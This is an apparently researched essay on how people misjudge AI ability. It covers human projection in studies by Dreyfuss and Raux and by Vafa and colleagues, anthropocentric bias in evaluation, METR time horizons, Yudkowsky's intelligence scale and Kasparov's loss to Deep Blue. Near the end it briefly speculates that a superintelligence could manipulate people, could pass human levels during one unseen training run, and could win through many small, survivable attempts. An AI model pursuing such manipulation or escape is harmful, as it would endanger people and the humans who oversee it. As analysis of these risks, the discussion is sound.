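Clear results don't convince everyone either. Tournament chess players have public ratings, but a study by Heck, Benjamin, Simons and Chabris, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found overconfidence in a sample of more than 3,000 of them. In his 2025 talk, Dunning mentioned new chess research in which players believed that their ratings understated their ability by up to 180 points on average. By the Elo formula, a player who was 180 points better than their rating would win about 74% of the points available against people with that rating, so their own rating would soon rise. This finding concerns how players see themselves, so it doesn't show that they underrate the people who beat them.

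People can also be too ready to believe a claim. In the same talk, Dunning described an experiment in which one group saw a set of scientific headlines and another saw the same headlines reversed, such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat" and "Fat contains more calories than pure alcohol". If people had no leaning towards true or false, the shares who called each version true would have averaged 50%, but they mostly averaged well above that. Knowing more science helped people somewhat to accept true headlines, but helped them more to reject false ones.

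This complicates the case of the student marking a logic test. She underrates a perfect paper because she has her own answer to every question. Without answers of her own, she might accept whatever sounded plausible. A non-expert who consults an AI could therefore reject a correct answer that contradicts a firm belief, or accept a wrong one on a subject they know nothing about. Dunning also cited an early 2025 test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, in which AI search tools often misidentified the sources of news excerpts without expressing any doubt. A reader who didn't know the source would have had little reason to question the answer.

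None of the grading experiments used an AI's answers. Unlike an exam paper, a chatbot can explain itself, which could matter a lot. Explanation helped Kruger and Dunning's weak students judge their own work. Those who read the training packet correctly sorted 9.3 of their ten answers into right and wrong, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. An AI that was better than its judges could in principle teach them enough to recognise that. But the packet taught correct logic, and the students who most needed it were the least able to tell whether that logic was correct.

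## Judging an AI by what people find hard

Someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add, so people who have seen them do calculus don't test their addition. With an AI this inference can fail. ChatGPT passed an operations management course from Wharton's MBA, yet it couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use "human projection" for the assumption that whatever predicts human performance also predicts AI performance. It resembles egocentric anchoring, except that people start from what humans in general find hard rather than from their own point of view.

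### What a failure reveals

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, an observer estimates the ability of an agent, either a person or an AI, by watching it succeed or fail. The observer believes that the agent has one level of ability across a whole field, such as mathematics, and that each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

The observer also believes that success at a hard task is the best sign of a strong agent, because weak agents rarely succeed at hard tasks, and that failure at an easy task is the best sign of a weak agent, because strong agents rarely fail at easy ones.

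Suppose an agent has either high or low ability, and the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. High-ability agents succeed at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. Low-ability agents succeed at 60% and 10%. High-ability agents therefore fail 5% of easy tasks and low-ability agents fail 40%, so the chance that an agent that fails an easy task has high ability is 5/(5 + 40), or 11%. For hard tasks, the failure rates are 50% and 90%, so the chance that an agent that fails one has high ability is 50/(50 + 90), or 36%.

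| What the observer sees | Belief in high ability | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% |
| Failure on an easy task | 11% | 14% |
| Failure on a hard task | 36% | 24% |
| Success on an easy task | 61% | 35% |
| Success on a hard task | 83% | 43% |

This is a sensible way to judge people, and the designers of standardised tests use much the same model to estimate pupils' ability. It goes wrong for an AI when the observer uses the wrong difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that the observer assigns to a task as

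perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

where λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who assumes that an AI finds hard exactly what people find hard. They derive the formula from an observer who has only a vague impression of what the AI finds hard and uses human difficulty to fill in the rest. The vaguer the impression, the higher λ.

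Projection misleads an observer if the AI's success is unrelated to how hard people find a task. Such an AI would get 72.5% of all tasks right if its ability were high and 35% if it were low (the averages of the rates above). Any failure should then lower the observer's belief in high ability to 30%, and any success should raise it to 67%. An observer who projects fully instead lowers that belief to 11% after a failure on an easy task and raises it to 83% after a success on a hard one, and both changes are much too large.

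### School mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, with about 40 adults per problem on average. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT got roughly one problem in five wrong whether people found the problems easy or hard, so anyone who used human difficulty to predict its answers would be misled.

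They then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person had solved each problem, and another group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. Neither group knew about the other, and nobody mentioned difficulty. On average, the second group put ChatGPT's chance of success at 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they overestimated it on the problems that people found easiest, at around 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, at 65%. ChatGPT's actual chance of success was about the same on both.

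For every 10-percentage-point increase in human difficulty, predictions fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 for a person. This might mean that people only partly believed that problems hard for humans are also hard for ChatGPT. But they may instead have thought that a machine is better at mathematics, and a very able agent's performance drops less on hard problems. In support of the second explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux found that among people predicting human performance, the predictions of the most optimistic tenth fell at almost the same rate as predictions for ChatGPT.

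In another part of the experiment, people saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction for a different, hard one. Based on the regression results, a success on a hard problem raised their predictions roughly 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy problem, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. In this experiment, then, successes on hard problems misled people more than failures on easy ones did.

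Not every AI shared ChatGPT 3.5's pattern of errors. Google's Bard, tested on the same problems, did worse on those that people found hard, so people who expected Bard to struggle with the same problems as humans would have been partly right. GPT-4 did only very slightly worse on them and got nearly everything right. The participants also had little experience with AI. Only 24% of those in the ChatGPT group who revised their predictions reported ever having interacted with one, and people who use one every day may have learned not to expect it to find the same things hard as they do.

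### Handing problems to "Morgan"

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically why people may keep projecting even after they have seen a lot of an AI's work. Someone who projects fully can never settle on using AI for one kind of task and people for another. If the AI beats people at hard tasks, they conclude that it is more able than people and expect it to win at easy tasks too. If it loses, they expect it to lose at everything. Someone who doesn't use AI never sees the evidence that would change their mind. When AI is improving, the theory predicts that people who project will first adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

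In the experiment, participants gave 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each kind. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others met a "black box" that the instructions described without reference to a human being. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73%. The black-box group also started with lower expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted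 for that.

The mistake lowered scores only slightly. The best choice would average about 14.4 correct answers out of 20, and using the AI for everything would average 13.2. Refusing the AI would have been much worse, since people alone would get only 10.1 right.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the headline figures, which come from only 117 people. Raux registered the study in advance in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (2024), planning for 300 to 320 participants. He predicted that the human-like version would lead more people to use the AI for everything and fewer to make the best choice. The first sample of 309 people confirmed only the first prediction. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they recruited a second, smaller sample and labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". Both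 samples showed more over-adoption with Morgan, but the result on best choices depends on the second sample.

The registration also mentioned running the reverse experiment, "if time and budget allow", to see whether a human-like AI makes more people reject AI entirely. That would have tested more directly whether projection leads people to dismiss a capable machine. The delegation results that Dreyfuss and Raux report are about over-adoption.

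### Wrong answers about car seats

Their field experiment did test whether odd mistakes put people off a good system. It used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org that matches each parent's question to a prepared answer. People have checked the answers, so Dewey's main failing is to return a good answer to a question the parent didn't ask.

Dreyfuss and Raux looked for pairs of real mistakes that were equally useless but differed in how strange they were. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might return advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Parents rated how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way.

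In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read three useful chatbot answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable mistakes for half the parents and unreasonable mistakes for the other half. Confidence in the chatbot fell in both groups, but by 80% more among those who saw unreasonable mistakes. The parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who saw reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is the better evidence.

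If a human librarian recommended baby food to someone who wanted a car seat, we might reasonably wonder whether the librarian was paying attention. But Dewey matches texts by a measure of similarity that differs somewhat from a human's, so a bizarre match may mean only that the two measures gave different results in that case. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who left because of the strange mistakes may have given up a good source of advice.

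Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that human projection is irrational. Most users know very little about how an AI works, and human performance is the best guide they have. Users could instead ignore human difficulty and learn task by task what the AI can do, but this might take so long that they would miss out on a useful tool. The better strategy depends on how closely the AI's difficulties track ours.

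### From one answer to the next

Mathematics problems can be ranked fairly clearly from easy to hard, but people also have to guess whether an AI that knows chemistry will know law. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from school subjects and law to puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

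For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, didn't affect how well they expected the model to do at arithmetic. When people did generalise, they did so consistently enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change their minds. BERT predicted that people change their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. How hard people find a question seems to matter too. If a model correctly answers a basic question about colours, people hardly change their view of how good it is at chemistry, but they are more likely to revise that view if it gets the colour question wrong.

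Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can give worse results. They imagine one AI that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Although the second is strictly better, its users may get more wrong answers. A user who sees the first AI fail at everything else will ask it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second do multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

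They looked for the same effect in eight real models by comparing people's predicted beliefs with the models' actual answers. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model that seems more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a user who demands 99% confidence. This suggests that a more capable model can make people overconfident in situations where mistakes are serious. But the scores for the cautious user ran only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, so GPT-4 was barely worse than the others. BERT also predicted the beliefs used in this comparison, so the result is partly a prediction about people rather than an observation of them.

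More recent experiments address related questions but don't replicate these. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 participants worked with an AI on several tasks. Their experience on one task influenced what they expected of the AI on an unrelated one, and they changed their minds less than the evidence warranted. The first finding doesn't fit well with the sitcom example, perhaps because working with an AI over many rounds gives people a general impression of it that a single answer doesn't.

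Obvious mistakes may also make people stop listening to an AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), when people who were already almost certain of an answer got contrary advice from an AI and largely ignored it, they changed their view on the next task in only 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But many of these people rarely changed their views anyway, and the evidence for an effect was mixed once the analysis allowed for this.

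People may expect AI to make the choices humans would make, as well as to find hard what humans find hard. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The study concerns preferences rather than ability, but it makes it less likely that people project human traits onto AI only when mathematics tests are involved.

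### When a failure hides an ability

Researchers who test AI can make similar mistakes. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use "anthropocentric bias" to mean judging language models by human standards without a good reason to think those standards apply. They worry that researchers have overcorrected in trying not to anthropomorphize. Researchers ask whether a model that does well really has the ability or got the answers by some trick, but they seldom ask whether a model that does badly was hindered by something unrelated to the ability. Psychologists routinely ask this about people, since a student who knows the material can still fail an exam because of nerves.

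One example is an early study that found people handled sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

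Whether a requirement is trivial can also depend on who has to meet it. Language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters, then did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers took this as evidence that the models can't really reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which people can do by looking back at it but the models did unreliably without extra tools. On this view, the new version tested the models' counting, even though it still tested people's ability to reason by analogy.

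A model may also fail because it had too little computation. Many language models answer badly when they must reply at once but well when they can first write out intermediate steps, just as many people can't do long division in their heads but can do it on paper. Someone who tested only the quick version would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. The model does as well as people or better, but the critic dismisses its success because it used a different method from theirs. They reply that if a model has learned a general way of adding numbers, it can add, even if no human adds that way. A model that had only memorised a table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Kasparov's surprise at Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice may have come from a similar assumption.

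People may judge models by a standard that humans don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of comparing nonhumans with an inflated picture of human ability. A critic might count every grammatical slip against a language model but dismiss people's slips as carelessness.

One could object that human performance is the only yardstick available, because humans are the only clear example of a mind that uses language and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept human performance as a starting point. But they oppose defining an ability partly by how humans do it, since a machine that works differently would then fail by definition.

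Their argument also carries a risk, which they don't dwell on, that anyone who wants to believe a model has an ability can blame every failure on something else. Lampinen's reply was convincing because he removed the supposed obstacle and the models then succeeded. Without a test like that, an excuse for the model is no better supported than the original criticism. The reason a model miscounts also makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on it for work that includes counting.

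### Where human difficulty does predict success

How hard a task is for people can help predict whether an AI will succeed at it, and one of the best-known measures of AI progress depends on this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports their time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and finds the length at which a system succeeds, say, half the time. This makes sense only if systems succeed less often as tasks get longer for people, and in software work they do. A system whose success rate stayed flat as tasks got harder for people, as ChatGPT 3.5's did on the TIMSS problems, would have no meaningful time horizon.

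One reason may be that longer tasks give any worker more chances to go wrong. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and can't fix its mistakes, it will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people. But length isn't the same as difficulty in Dreyfuss and Raux's sense. Almost anyone can copy out a long document given enough hours, but very few people can solve some short riddles. METR's results therefore support using the time a task takes people to predict how well AI will do at software tasks, but they don't show that an AI will struggle with whatever people find hard.

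Studies of recent language models mostly find that the tasks people find hard partly overlap with those models find hard. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models at tasks that depend on how well they represent the meaning of texts. Models tended to score well on the same tasks as people, with a rank correlation of 0.52, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 an identical order. For GPT-5 it was 0.47. These figures are rough because they are based on only 19 combinations of task and language. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that sentence structures that are hard for people also tend to be hard for models, although the strongest models outperformed people on them.

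Language models sometimes fail on different tasks than people do. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models solving word puzzles missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy and the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary. Puzzle difficulty also matched more closely among the models than between any model and people. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools results on using language models to mark short answers, found that the questions on which human markers disagree are not reliably the ones models mark badly, and warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty". Human markers tend to disagree when an answer is ambiguous or the marking scheme is vague, while models often fail because of children's spelling or the way the models split words into pieces.

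Language models, in turn, can misjudge what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models estimate how hard test questions would be for students. The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and the advanced models tended to overestimate the students. Larger models were not reliably better at estimating difficulty.

How hard people find a task can be a very misleading guide to how well a model will do it, even where people and models tend to find the same things hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles and compared their results with three human judgements on each puzzle. Models generally did better on puzzles that more of the humans had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 47% of the puzzles that all three had got right and 18% of the 43 that all three had missed. But GPT-5.6 Sol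 solved 72.5% of those same 43. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single explanation for its success, though the model seemed better at coming up with candidate answers and choosing between them.

Even if a person correctly judges that one task is harder than another for an AI, the AI may still be able to do the harder one. To find an AI's limits, someone has to test it, and test again when a new version comes out.

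Human difficulty is probably a fair guide to where an AI will fail when people and machines fail for the same reasons, as when a task has many steps or its instructions are ambiguous. It is a poor guide when the failure comes from a limit that only one of them has, such as people's small working memory or a language model's inability to see the individual letters in a word. It also becomes less useful as an AI improves. GPT-4 got so few of the TIMSS problems wrong that human difficulty had little left to predict. A superintelligence could do nearly everything that people can do, so ranking tasks by human difficulty would reveal almost nothing about where it would fail.

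Before that, AI could become dangerous in some fields while still making mistakes in others that no child would make. People who see those mistakes may conclude that the whole system is stupid, as the parents who saw Dewey's strangest answers seem to have done. People who first see the system's best work in mathematics may instead assume that it can run a company or plan a war. That error would be just as large, and people's tendency to project human traits onto AI would explain it equally well.

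## How much room there is above human ability

Yudkowsky thinks the best human minds are nowhere near the limit of what thinking can achieve. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he explains why he puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on a very long scale of intelligence. If the best human minds were already close to the limit, a superintelligence could not be far beyond us, and it would be roughly right to picture it as a very clever colleague.

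He argues that everyday life gives us the wrong scale because the only minds we deal with socially are human. His diagram starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee and continues far past Einstein. He puts Einstein very close to the idiot because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks Einstein may have had a few minor "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from theirs, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius.

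The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at the Singularity Summit in 2006. According to Yudkowsky, Hofstadter said it seemed wrong and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky doesn't report Hofstadter's reasons. Yudkowsky reserved the right-hand side for things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. He admits that he got the idea from science fiction at twelve, and that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.

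The diagram combines two claims, that the human range is narrow and that a great deal of ability lies above it. Hofstadter's remark challenges only the first. In a 2023 interview, part of which appears in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said he was terrified that AI would become "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". He could have believed this in 2006 without contradicting himself, since Einstein could be far above most people and still far below a machine.

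### How long machines took to cross the human range

If engineers also need little work to take AI across the human range, AI should go from ordinary to outstanding very quickly. Scott Alexander spells this out in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Even if AI needed ten years to get from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. Alexander found this argument very convincing until he saw the figures Katja Grace had gathered for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

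The table shows how long programs took to cross the human range in five tasks. The chess time comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and the Go time from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The other three times also come from AI Impacts (2020).

| Task | Start and end of the crossing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
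| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

In 1957, soon after chess programs could first play, they were rated around 800, about the level of a human beginner. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, and by 2020 the best program had reached 3558. The highest human rating up to 2020 was 2882. Programs therefore took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining about 43 points a year, and they did not slow down after passing it, gaining about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020.

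These figures are rough. The 1957 rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Grace couldn't find his sources. The ratings of programs and people also come from different lists. But no plausible correction would reduce 49 years to a few days.

Go progressed less evenly. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, but as late as September 2015 none had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Someone who followed only the professional game would have seen a sudden leap, but programs had been improving through the amateur ranks for decades.

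The times also depend on what counts as the start. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and went from knowing only the rules to beating everyone within hours or days. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* doesn't count this as a fast crossing of the human range, because other programs had reached a weak human level decades earlier. That seems right for judging how much warning the public gets. But the essay acknowledges that the self-play figure might better indicate how quickly a future system would cross the range. If a developer could train a general AI in the same way, it might pass every human level during one training run, before anyone outside the company had seen it.

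There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the table. Most of its entries are games, and for some tasks, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out, researchers have compared programs only with experts, so nobody knows when the programs passed the average person. The three years for ImageNet cover the gap between untrained and trained people, which is probably much smaller than the gap between a beginner and a world champion. Still, where Grace had the best records, programs took decades to cross the human range.

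### Similar brains and very different results

Yudkowsky's argument from anatomy seems hard to reconcile with these results. If two brains have nearly the same design, it is unclear why engineers needed half a century to get chess programs from one brain's level to the other's.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the gap between an average person and a genius may consist largely of small genetic faults in a design that was very hard to produce. Every generation inherits new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people will always carry some that impair their thinking. A random change to a machine is likewise more likely to make it worse than better. An engineer who has matched the faulty version may still have most of the work to do.

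Similar designs can perform very differently. Human bodies are nearly identical in plan, but the fastest runners run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners and a mile about four times as fast. AI Impacts found large differences in intellectual work too. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. A 1957 study found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. AI Impacts cautions that training and other skills could account for much of this.

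Alexander suggests another explanation. A child whose fast computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft might build a calculator out of the game's blocks, but the calculator would be extremely slow. People may play chess in a similar way, with a brain that evolved for other things, and the best players may have found a way to use more of its power. In that case, the weakest human players would be close to the worst possible player, and the human range would cover most of the distance from useless to excellent.

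Comparisons with animals could show whether the human range is narrow, but they depend heavily on how one measures a gap. Alexander uses the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Humans are further from chimpanzees than chimpanzees are from mice if one subtracts these figures (5 versus 2), but closer if one divides them (3 times versus 5 times).

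The same thing happens with a learning test that a commenter on *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* found, in which subjects had to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Chimpanzees needed 1,310 attempts to learn the task, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans 138. If we subtract these numbers, the children are about as far from the best humans as from the chimpanzees, but if we divide them, the children are much closer to the chimpanzees. (Age probably explains a good part of the difference between the humans.) Yudkowsky's line has no units, so nobody can tell whether he drew the distances correctly until he says what they measure.

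### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 someone on social media wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. But he pointed out that AI had covered that distance in about five years, less than 7% of its 75-year history, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1.

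Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the admission. He considered the chart the most obvious case in which Yudkowsky and his allies had been wrong about how AI would develop, and he complained that they had never publicly addressed it. Another commenter objected that the essay was about how much intelligence is possible, not how fast AI would get there. Shlegeris agreed and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told him that he had understood the concession correctly the first time. It concerned how long AI takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and neither of them had been discussing the space above Einstein.

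Yudkowsky's defence is only partly convincing. Five years is a short time to write laws or retrain a workforce, so the chart was a better warning than a forecast of slow progress over half a century would have been. But five years is much longer than the day or two that Alexander understood the argument to allow. The percentage also depends heavily on counting the decades when AI had almost no general ability. Chess programs reached beginner level immediately, so crossing the human range took nearly all of the time until they passed the best humans.

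It is also hard to say when a language model enters or leaves the human range, because it can do far better than most people at one task and far worse at another. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* warns that calling an AI "human level" reduces many separate abilities to a yes or no. Single tasks are easier to judge. In the 2026 tests on Dutch word puzzles, Aya Expanse 32B, released in 2024, failed many that all three human judges solved, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of those that all three missed. These results don't establish that models crossed the human range in about two years, because Aya was not among the strongest models of its time and three people can't represent the whole range.

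The record so far also cannot rule out a much faster crossing later. People designed every chess program in Grace's history, but Yudkowsky's predictions of a rise over weeks or hours were about an AI that improves itself. AI Impacts agrees that past crossings would be weaker evidence about progress of that kind.

### Arguments for a ceiling

Evidence about the width of the human range doesn't show what lies above it, and AI Impacts says that its page on human intelligence leaves this question aside. Yudkowsky mainly argues that evolution designed the brain for hunting deer and then arguing over who gets the meat, not for research. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration, even though trillions of synapses are firing. He also calculates that someone who had an important insight every five minutes, for 16 hours a day, would have 5,760 a month.

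The multiplication example gives a good reason to think that a better design is possible. The insight figure is a much weaker reason, because it holds only if each insight can follow immediately from the last. Scientists often have to wait for an experiment before they have anything new to think about.

Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that greater intelligence would not remove the wait for experimental results. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. In his view, nobody can work out how cells age just by reading existing research. Cells take days, months or years to show the effect of a treatment, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so someone still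 has to check them against it.

This is a good argument against expecting a machine to cure cancer in an afternoon, but it is weaker when the machine already has the information it needs. A program looking for a flaw in published software can test its guesses on a copy within seconds, and a chess program doesn't need a laboratory.

Kelly also argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is made up of many different abilities. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but we don't call it a genius. He expects engineering trade-offs to make a mind that does everything worse at each task than a specialist. He compares this with physical machines, which together can outrun and outlift any person, although no single machine beats an average human at everything physical.

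He is right that no single line can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, but that is little reassurance about machines. A set of specialised AIs working together could be better than people at almost everything that decides a conflict, even if each was poor outside its speciality. An army with tanks, aircraft and radar similarly doesn't need one machine that can do everything a soldier can. The definition of superintelligence also doesn't depend on adding all tasks up into one score.

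Kelly's last argument about ceilings is that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence probably isn't either. He asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, or only a little below it. A limit can be finite and still be very far away, as the speed of light is for a runner. In games, we can check whether humans are near the limit. Going by their ratings, the highest-rated human on record would score only about 2 points in 100 games against the chess program rated 3558. Five months after AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player, a new version beat the old one in 89 games out of 100. Humans had played Go for centuries without coming close to the limit of how well it can be played.

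### Predictions that nobody can make

A more precise argument for ceilings comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that a task can leave little room above human ability either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is too hard for any intelligence to do well. They argue that predicting a chaotic system is often that hard.

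Suppose that a forecaster's error doubles every day. The forecast stays useful for

number of days = log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

so halving the initial error buys only one more day. Measurements a thousand times more precise buy about ten days, and a million times more precise about twenty. Eventually the forecaster runs into quantum uncertainty, which no instrument can remove. Real weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess from past climate records. A superintelligence could push that back somewhat, but it couldn't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

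Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, an AI would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period. They note that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but that it is an open question whether the whole brain does. They also accept that many tasks leave plenty of room above human ability, and that even in a chaotic system a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

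Two replies in the online discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argue that ability can exceed the human level without reaching omniscience, and that a capable AI would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A con artist can't foresee everything the victim will say, but listens and adjusts. Backgammon players can't predict the dice, but the better player still wins more often.

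Chance does make a better player's advantage less reliable, but this matters less the more games the two sides play. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each game, independently of the others, will lose a single game 45% of the time, but will win most of 101 games about 84% of the time and most of 1,001 games more than 99.9% of the time. A superintelligence that could make many small attempts and survive its failures would therefore be much more dangerous than one that had to stake everything on a single unpredictable event.

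### What is left of the scale argument

The idea that AI would move quickly through the range of human ability because human brains are so alike has not proved true as a general rule. People who expected AI to take several years to go from mediocre to brilliant were closer to the truth than those who expected days, and were not underestimating AI.

The claim that there is room above human ability has held up much better. In chess and Go, programs passed the best human and kept improving. People who assume that AI will level off near the best human because they can't picture anything better would have been badly wrong about both games. They would need another reason to expect a plateau in other tasks, such as a proof that the task is chaotic or a need for slow experiments.

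Anyone who says that people underestimate superintelligence therefore has to specify the task. Chaos theory gives us good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could forecast next year's storms. But it doesn't give us reason to doubt that a superintelligence could find security flaws faster than any human team, and neither does the fact that intelligence has many dimensions.

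## How earlier forecasts of machine ability turned out

Before programs overtook the best humans at chess and Go, leading players of both games said publicly that they would beat the machines. The details of these cases only partly support the claim, often made by writers on AI, that the players couldn't imagine a machine playing well in its own way.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In 1989, after two top grandmasters had lost to computers, an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world champion. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* quotes his reply. He called the idea ridiculous and said that a machine would always be a tool to help players prepare. He also said that no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination, and asked whether the interviewer could see a machine writing a novel or conducting their interview.

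In 1989, Garry Kasparov seems to have assumed that beating him would take intuition and that a machine couldn't have any. In February 1996 he lost his first game against IBM's Deep Blue, which stunned him with a pawn sacrifice, and he admitted that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence. But he also concluded that the computer needed something concrete to calculate towards, such as winning a piece or attacking the king, and played aimlessly without it. He spent the other five games denying it such goals and won the match 4–2. He judged the machine's intelligence inflexible and thought he had "a few years left". He lost the rematch fifteen months later, by 3½ to 2½.

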